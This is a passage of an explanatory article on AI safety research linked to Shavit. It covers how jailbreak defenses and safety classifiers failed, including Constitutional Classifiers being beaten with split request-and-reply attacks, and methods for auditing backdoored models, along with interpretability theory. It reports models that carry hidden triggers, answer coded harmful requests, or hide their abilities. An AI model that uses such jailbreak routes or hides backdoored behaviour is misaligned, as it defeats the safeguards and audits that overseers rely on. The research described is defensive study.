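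### The defenses and how they failed

The group tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests. They also fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 on 3,725 known attacks, mixed with ordinary requests so that the models wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Finally, they tested five existing classifiers. Three checked only the model's reply, while the other two, called transcript classifiers, checked both the request and the reply to determine whether to block.

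Their own defense was also a transcript classifier, built by giving GPT-4o written instructions. It first marks off the conversation clearly so that GPT-4o is less likely to mistake something in it for an instruction. GPT-4o then reasons through a checklist that covers whether someone is trying to manipulate the classifier, whether the user asks for dangerous information, and whether the reply accidentally gives any away. Finally, an ordinary program, a parser, checks that every answer is present and in the expected form. A single "yes" or a malformed answer blocks the reply, so an attack that makes GPT-4o stray from the checklist is likely to be blocked.

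Every defense failed at least once:

- **Safety training.** Among the seven models, only the two versions of GPT-3.5 fell for any of 321 known jailbreaks. But the group found by hand a kind of request that got harmful help from all seven, in at least 2 of 10 tries each.
- **Training on known attacks.** An automated attack drew 338 suspicious replies from the original GPT-3.5 and only one from the three retrained versions, which proved to be a false alarm. The handwritten request still worked on all three, in 10% to 60% of tries. As in Go, the training had protected the model against attacks like those it had seen.
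- **Existing classifiers.** All five handled the 321 known jailbreaks perfectly. All five failed against text written to mislead the classifier itself, including the GPT-4o-based one that had withstood the handwritten request.
- **The new transcript classifier.** In a public challenge with more than 3,000 attempts, people found six attacks that worked, and the group used what they learned to improve the instructions. The classifier then held up against everything except one of the 321 known jailbreaks, which beat it consistently.

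### How one miss in 321 becomes 100%

That one miss gave the new classifier the worst possible score on the known jailbreaks, 100%, because of how the group measured classifiers.

Most classifiers give each conversation a score for how harmful it seems, and the operator chooses a threshold at which to block. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. The group took the attacks that had produced harmful replies and found the lowest score $t$ that the classifier gave any of them. With the threshold at $t$, it would have stopped them all. They then measured the cost on AlpacaEval, a standard set of ordinary requests:

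$$R = \frac{\text{harmless requests scoring } t \text{ or more}}{\text{all harmless requests}}.$$

They counted a classifier as broken if $R$ was above 5%.

In a made-up example, five successful attacks score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, and 4 of 1,000 harmless requests score 0.60 or more. Then $t = 0.60$ and $R$ is 0.4%. If a sixth successful attack scores only 0.02, $t$ falls to 0.02, and if 300 of the harmless requests score at least that much, $R$ rises to 30%.

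The checklist classifier either blocks or allows a request, which amounts to a score of 1 or 0. The jailbreak it missed scored 0, so $t = 0$. Every harmless request scores at least 0, so $R$ is 100%. Moving the threshold can stop that jailbreak only by refusing every request, and this would be true even if the classifier had missed just one attack in a million.

This is a fair way to answer the group's question of whether any defense stops every attack. Once a jailbreak that works consistently spreads, it hardly matters that 320 others fail. But the metric is a poor measure of how much protection a classifier gives. Against the other kinds of attack, the same classifier scored 0.12%, meaning that at its normal setting it blocks about one harmless request in 800. The metric also favors classifiers that score requests on a scale, because their threshold is set after the attacks are known, which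 no operator can do. And $t$ can only fall as people try more attacks, so more testing can only make a defense look worse.

But "1 in 321" understates the classifier's miss rate, because most of the 321 jailbreaks produced nothing harmful even without a classifier. The version of GPT-3.5 used in this test gave harmful help in about 6.5% of cases, or 21. If it gave roughly the same replies when the classifier was on, the classifier missed one of about 21 harmful replies, or about 5%. The older classifiers missed none. Wang and colleagues blamed the limits of writing instructions by hand, and suggested fine-tuning the classifier instead.

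### Who did what

The paper lists what each of its ten authors contributed. Wang led and scoped the project and wrote the classifiers' instructions. John Hughes led the attacks on the language models and the fine-tuning, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic set the initial direction. Shavit was one of six who advised on the research and gave feedback. So he did not design the classifier, and the paper does not distinguish his advice from that of the other five.

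Searches of the web and the news under his name found no statement or signature by Shavit on AI risk, safety or governance.

### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The models in the study are now outdated, and classifiers have become much better. Perez, Mrinank Sharma and Jesse Mu, who all co-wrote the jailbreak paper, also worked on *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published a month after the jailbreak paper. Anthropic fine-tuned one classifier to read requests and another to read replies. Language models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The reply classifier updates its score with every token and can stop a reply before it is finished.

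Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the defense, with rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across a whole field. The test was ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version, trained to detect chemical weapons content, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

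This is a looser standard than the one in the jailbreak paper. Attackers did get some harmful information out of the early version, and a classifier that stops 95% of attempts would fail a test that allows no failures. Sharma and colleagues argued that universal jailbreaks are the ones that matter, because a novice would need reliable help at many steps of a long project. They also used language models to grade the results. The grader was separate from the classifiers, which avoids the simple form of the circularity problem, but the test would not reveal any weakness they shared.

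A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had got past the pair of classifiers using requests and replies that look harmless separately and harmful only when read together. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply in light of the request, as a transcript classifier does. It took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so they put lighter checks in front of it. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a weighted sum of the guarded model's own activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier, and the final decision is based on both scores.

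The group compared four versions. A "serious attack" is one that got more than five of eight weapons questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Attack attempts | Serious attacks found | Running cost (old pair = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
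| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest gain. The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found so few serious attacks. At the old pair of classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four, so finding only one could be partly luck. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the rewards and questions changed during testing. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but in their own comparison the old pair refused only 0.073%, a much smaller difference.

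Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of trying. Participants in the bounty program also found none for the previous version, which used the small and large classifiers, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

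## Can a model's weights be made to reveal what it has learned?

A model can behave normally until someone types a secret phrase. The phrase is called a trigger, and the hidden behavior it sets off is a backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a model on chosen data that its later users may never see. A classifier that checks conversations one at a time won't expose such a model. But users often have the model's weights, and Shavit has co-written papers on two ways to use them. One is to train the model to describe how fine-tuning changed it. The other is to use the pattern of a network's weights to work out what it computes.

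### Asking a model how it changed

Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives the weight diff, a list of up to billions of small numbers that nobody can read directly. Goel and three colleagues, including Shavit and his student Tony Wang, set the task of answering in words a question about the difference between a given model $M$ and a fine-tuned version $M'$. Research on the insides of neural networks often has no known correct answer to check against, but here researchers can write the answer first, such as "this model likes to bring up basketball", and then fine-tune a model to make it true.

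Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), relies on low-rank adapters. One weight matrix $W$ in a language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. A low-rank adapter leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. At rank 1 the adapter has 8,192 numbers to train, and at rank 16 it has 131,072, still less than 1% of $W$. Because adapters only add to the weights, a model can carry two at once. DIT uses one for the fine-tuning and a second to make the model describe it:

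1. Choose a question, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and thousands of possible answers.
2. For each answer $y_i$, have another language model write replies that fit it, and fine-tune a copy of $M$ on them. This gives a model $M_i$ that has changed in a known way.
3. Train a single new adapter $D$ for all these models. Add it to one of them, ask the question, and adjust $D$ to make the right answer more likely, leaving the weights of $M_i$ fixed.
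4. Add $D$ to a fine-tuned model that played no part in the training, and ask the same question.

Step 3 minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\log P_{M_i \oplus D}\left(y_{i,t} \mid q_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right),$$

where $M_i \oplus D$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter added, $q_i$ is the question and $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the right answer. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one that it gives 0.01 adds 4.6. The question was the same every time in these experiments, so only the weight diff could determine which answer was right. The adapter therefore had to learn a general way of getting the answer out of a changed model.

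### Hidden topics and headlines

For the first test, the group made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with its own hidden topic. A sentence giving a "SEP code" that began with the right three digits triggered the topic. For example, a model whose topic was the NBA would then compare language models to star basketball players. Training penalized any departure from the original model's replies when the code was wrong or missing, so ordinary questions revealed little about the topic.

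The group trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the correct answer. ("Jazz Education" scored 3 when the topic was "Jazz Documentaries".) On Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, DIT averaged 4.76. Asking the model directly scored 1.21, and guessing the topic from its replies to 20 fixed questions scored 1.38. The conference version by Goel and colleagues added an agent built on GPT-5.1, which could send 20 messages it chose itself to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The agent did worse than the method using fixed questions.

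The adapter also worked on an unfamiliar trigger, an invisible character. It scored 4.66 when the character was at the start of the message and 4.58 when the character was at a random position. The adapter was trained only on rank-1 changes, but it also worked on higher-rank changes and, to some extent, on models in which fine-tuning had changed all the weights.

For the second test, GPT-4o mini wrote 100 stories for each of 8,860 headlines, spreading the headline's content across each story so that no single sentence revealed it. The group fine-tuned a separate model on each headline's stories. A new adapter was trained on 8,760 of these models and then had to produce the headlines for the other 100. It scored 4.22, against 1.00 for simply asking the fine-tuned models. It also did better than having the fine-tuned model write a story and another model summarize it.

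### Two failures

The group then tried each adapter on the other task. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B:

| Adapter trained on | Hidden topics | Headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter, simply asking | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Almost nothing carried over, which is a serious problem for anyone checking an unfamiliar model without knowing what kind of change to expect. Goel and colleagues blamed their small, uniform training set and thought a larger, more varied one might help.

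The second failure came when they trained another adapter on the hidden-topic models to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test codes right on any of the five models they tried. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 tries, so 500 failures are consistent with chance.

They suspect that finding a hidden behavior's trigger is harder than finding the behavior itself, and compare the problem to a short program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so means undoing the scrambling, which good scrambling functions make practically impossible. Similarly, an adapter may only need to activate the hidden behavior inside the model to identify it, but to identify the trigger it would have to work backward through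 the model's trigger detector.

They concede that this is partly speculation. The analogy also doesn't fit their test very well, because three digits allow only 1,000 codes and someone who knew the sentence could try them all. The failure may just mean that a model can't carry out such a search while producing one short answer. They suggest combining self-description with a search.

Auditors can use DIT to learn what a backdoor makes a model do, but not what triggers it. Past backdoor-hunting competitions mostly gave entrants the behavior and asked them to find the trigger, so auditors could use DIT to identify a behavior and then a search program to find its trigger. But every model in the hidden-topic test had a hidden topic, so the scores don't show how often the adapter would wrongly report one for a clean model. A third weakness, which Goel and colleagues listed in a post about the paper,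 is that the answers come with no "certification of correctness", and language models can make things up or, more speculatively, deceive.

### Later tests

Two months later, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, avoided building thousands of altered models by training a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training tasks included classifying text and predicting the words around a passage. None of them used activations from fine-tuned models, but the oracle could still recover some of what such models had learned from fine-tuning. On models that hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It matched or beat the best alternative on three of four auditing tasks. *Building Better Activation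 Oracles* (2026) points out that such scores are hard to judge, because an oracle might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could.

In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), the direct successor to DIT, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues used a model with 70 billion weights and a much wider range of planted behaviors, and added a round of training that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. These changes largely overcame the failure to transfer. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors that they were trained not to disclose, an AI investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model and succeeded if at least one was right.

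The adapter also detected an attack that Wang helped describe in 2024, in which fine-tuning teaches a model to answer harmful requests written in a secret code. It detected seven of nine such models at least once in five runs. It reported that the models had stopped refusing harmful requests but never mentioned the code, much as DIT had left out the triggers.

The adapter often gave false alarms. On two models that deliberately hide their abilities, 33% of its responses described such hiding, but so did 15.8% of its responses on AuditBench models, which had other hidden behaviors. At those rates, if one model in ten were hiding its abilities, a single report of hiding would be right only about 19% of the time.

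Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong marks in a model's activations, which simple tools can read. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined whether 213 fine-tuned models published by others had each become safer or riskier as a side effect.

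The results were modest on the test closest to what an auditor would face, where both the models and the kinds of harm were new to the adapters. A standard adapter chose correctly among "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier" 47% of the time on one base model and 44% on another. An improved adapter, which processes the fine-tuning's effect on each layer separately, reached 56% and 52%. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 48% and 51%. Accuracy favors that strategy, however, and both adapters beat it on a measure that gives the three answers equal weight.

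### How many features fit in a network?

Shavit's other approach started from theory. A feature is a property of the input that a network detects, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. Large models appear to have far more features than neurons, which is possible because few features are active at once. A network can represent each feature as a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many patterns. This arrangement, called superposition, is a main reason why studying neurons one at a time explains little.

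In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) distinguished representing features from computing with them. Representing $m$ features can take as few as about $\log m$ neurons, because a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of almost perpendicular directions. But a network also has to combine active features into new ones. Their main example is a layer that computes many ANDs at once, each active only when both of its inputs are.

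Their lower bound comes from counting, and a simpler task shows how. Suppose a network must output its $m$ input features in a different order. There are $m!$ possible orders. If the network's design is fixed, only its parameters (its weights and other adjustable numbers) can determine the order, so each order needs its own setting. With $b$ bits of parameters there are $2^b$ settings, and therefore

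$$2^b \geq m!, \qquad b \geq \log_2(m!) \approx m\log_2 m.$$

If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs on the order of $m \log m$ parameters. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ weights, so $n$ must be at least on the order of $\sqrt{m \log m}$. The argument doesn't depend on how the network computes. Adler and Shavit proved that the bound also holds for networks that sometimes make mistakes.

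For a million features, $\log_2 m$ is about 20, so, ignoring constants, about 20 neurons are enough to represent them. Computing with them takes at least $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 20}$, or about 4,500 neurons, and 20 million parameters. A network with one neuron per feature would need a million. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes the ANDs without error using on the order of $\sqrt{m}\log m$ neurons, or 20,000 here, so the lower bound is close to the best possible.

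The bound implies that $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, which rules out a number exponential in $n$. It also limits how far the pruning and quantization that Neural Magic worked on can shrink a network, since the compressed network still needs enough bits to compute its features. But the bound is only a maximum, so it can't be used to determine how many features a particular model computes or what they are. It also assumes that a layer's inputs and outputs are both in superposition. Earlier work by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni represented each input and output separately, and needed fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's bound.

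Whether ordinary training produces networks that compute this way is a separate question. Two 2026 papers on small trained networks have opposing titles: *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* and *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. An $L^4$ loss raises each error to the fourth power, so training concentrates on the largest errors.

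### Reading a network from plus and minus signs

Shavit and Adler looked for their own design in trained networks, together with Dan Alistarh. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, mostly ignored the exact size of each weight and recorded only whether it was positive, negative or zero. Suppose a network has four yes-or-no inputs and three neurons, with these signs:

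| Neuron | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | + | + | + | + |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | + | + |

Columns a and b match, and so do c and d. Inputs with matching columns go to the same set of neurons, where the network can combine them, so the table suggests the formula "(a AND b) OR (c AND d)".

To see it work, let every positive weight be 1, and let each neuron add up its inputs, subtract 1 and turn negative results into zero. If a and b are on, neurons 1 and 2 each give 1, for a total of 2. If a and c are on, neuron 2 still gives 1, although neither AND is true. Neurons 1 and 3 give 0, so the total is only 1. An output that requires a total of 2 is therefore always right. Neuron 2 makes no sense alone, because it takes part in both ANDs, but the set of neurons does. (This example saves no neurons. Savings appear when many ANDs share them.)

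Adler and colleagues found such shared sets in trained networks far more often than chance would produce. They fully worked out how two kinds of network operate from the weights alone, without running them. One kind computed formulas like the one above, an OR of ANDs with no NOTs, and the other did a one-dimensional version of a vision task. They also found the same coding in networks trained on several other kinds of formula. As formulas grew, the networks ran out of room for the codes and accuracy broke down, which offers a mechanical explanation of why a model's size limits what it can do.

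The study covers only Boolean functions, in which every input and output is true or false, and almost all the networks had a single hidden layer. The group proposed a way to handle deeper networks, but its results on them are preliminary, and language models have dozens of layers.

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), which Shavit also co-wrote, tested the theory by changing networks. If features interfere because they share neurons, splitting each neuron into several and dividing its weights among them should help, even though the total number of nonzero weights stays the same. On Boolean tasks, splitting reduced interference and raised accuracy. The version at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML reports that even random splits gave nearly the same benefit. This supports the claim that shared neurons cause interference, but it is weaker evidence for any exact code, since the splits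 didn't have to follow one.

### What can each method verify?

DIT and its successors work on language models with billions of weights, and the auditor doesn't need to know which behavior to look for. But the adapter's answer alone doesn't show whether it is true. Goel and colleagues could score their adapter's answers because they had planted the topics themselves. An auditor who got the answer "NBA" from an unfamiliar model would want to see that model bring up basketball, which requires the trigger. Finding the trigger would confirm the report, but a failed search could mean either that the report was false or that the search was too weak. A report of no hidden behavior also proves little, since Shenoy and colleagues' adapter never gave a correct description for 6 of the 56 AuditBench models.

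Reading the signs of the weights gives a formula that anyone can test against the network. With 16 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all 65,536 combinations. A backdoor is a kind of AND, active when the trigger and an ordinary request occur together, so a complete reading of the weights would include the condition that DIT misses.

Nobody has such a reading of a language model, and producing one could be a big job. Adler and Shavit's result suggests that one layer of 10,000 neurons could compute up to about 7.5 million features, again ignoring constants. Even a complete reading might not reveal the trigger if the model's trigger detector worked like the scrambling program. The auditor would know that a trigger existed and what it did, but not what to type to activate it.
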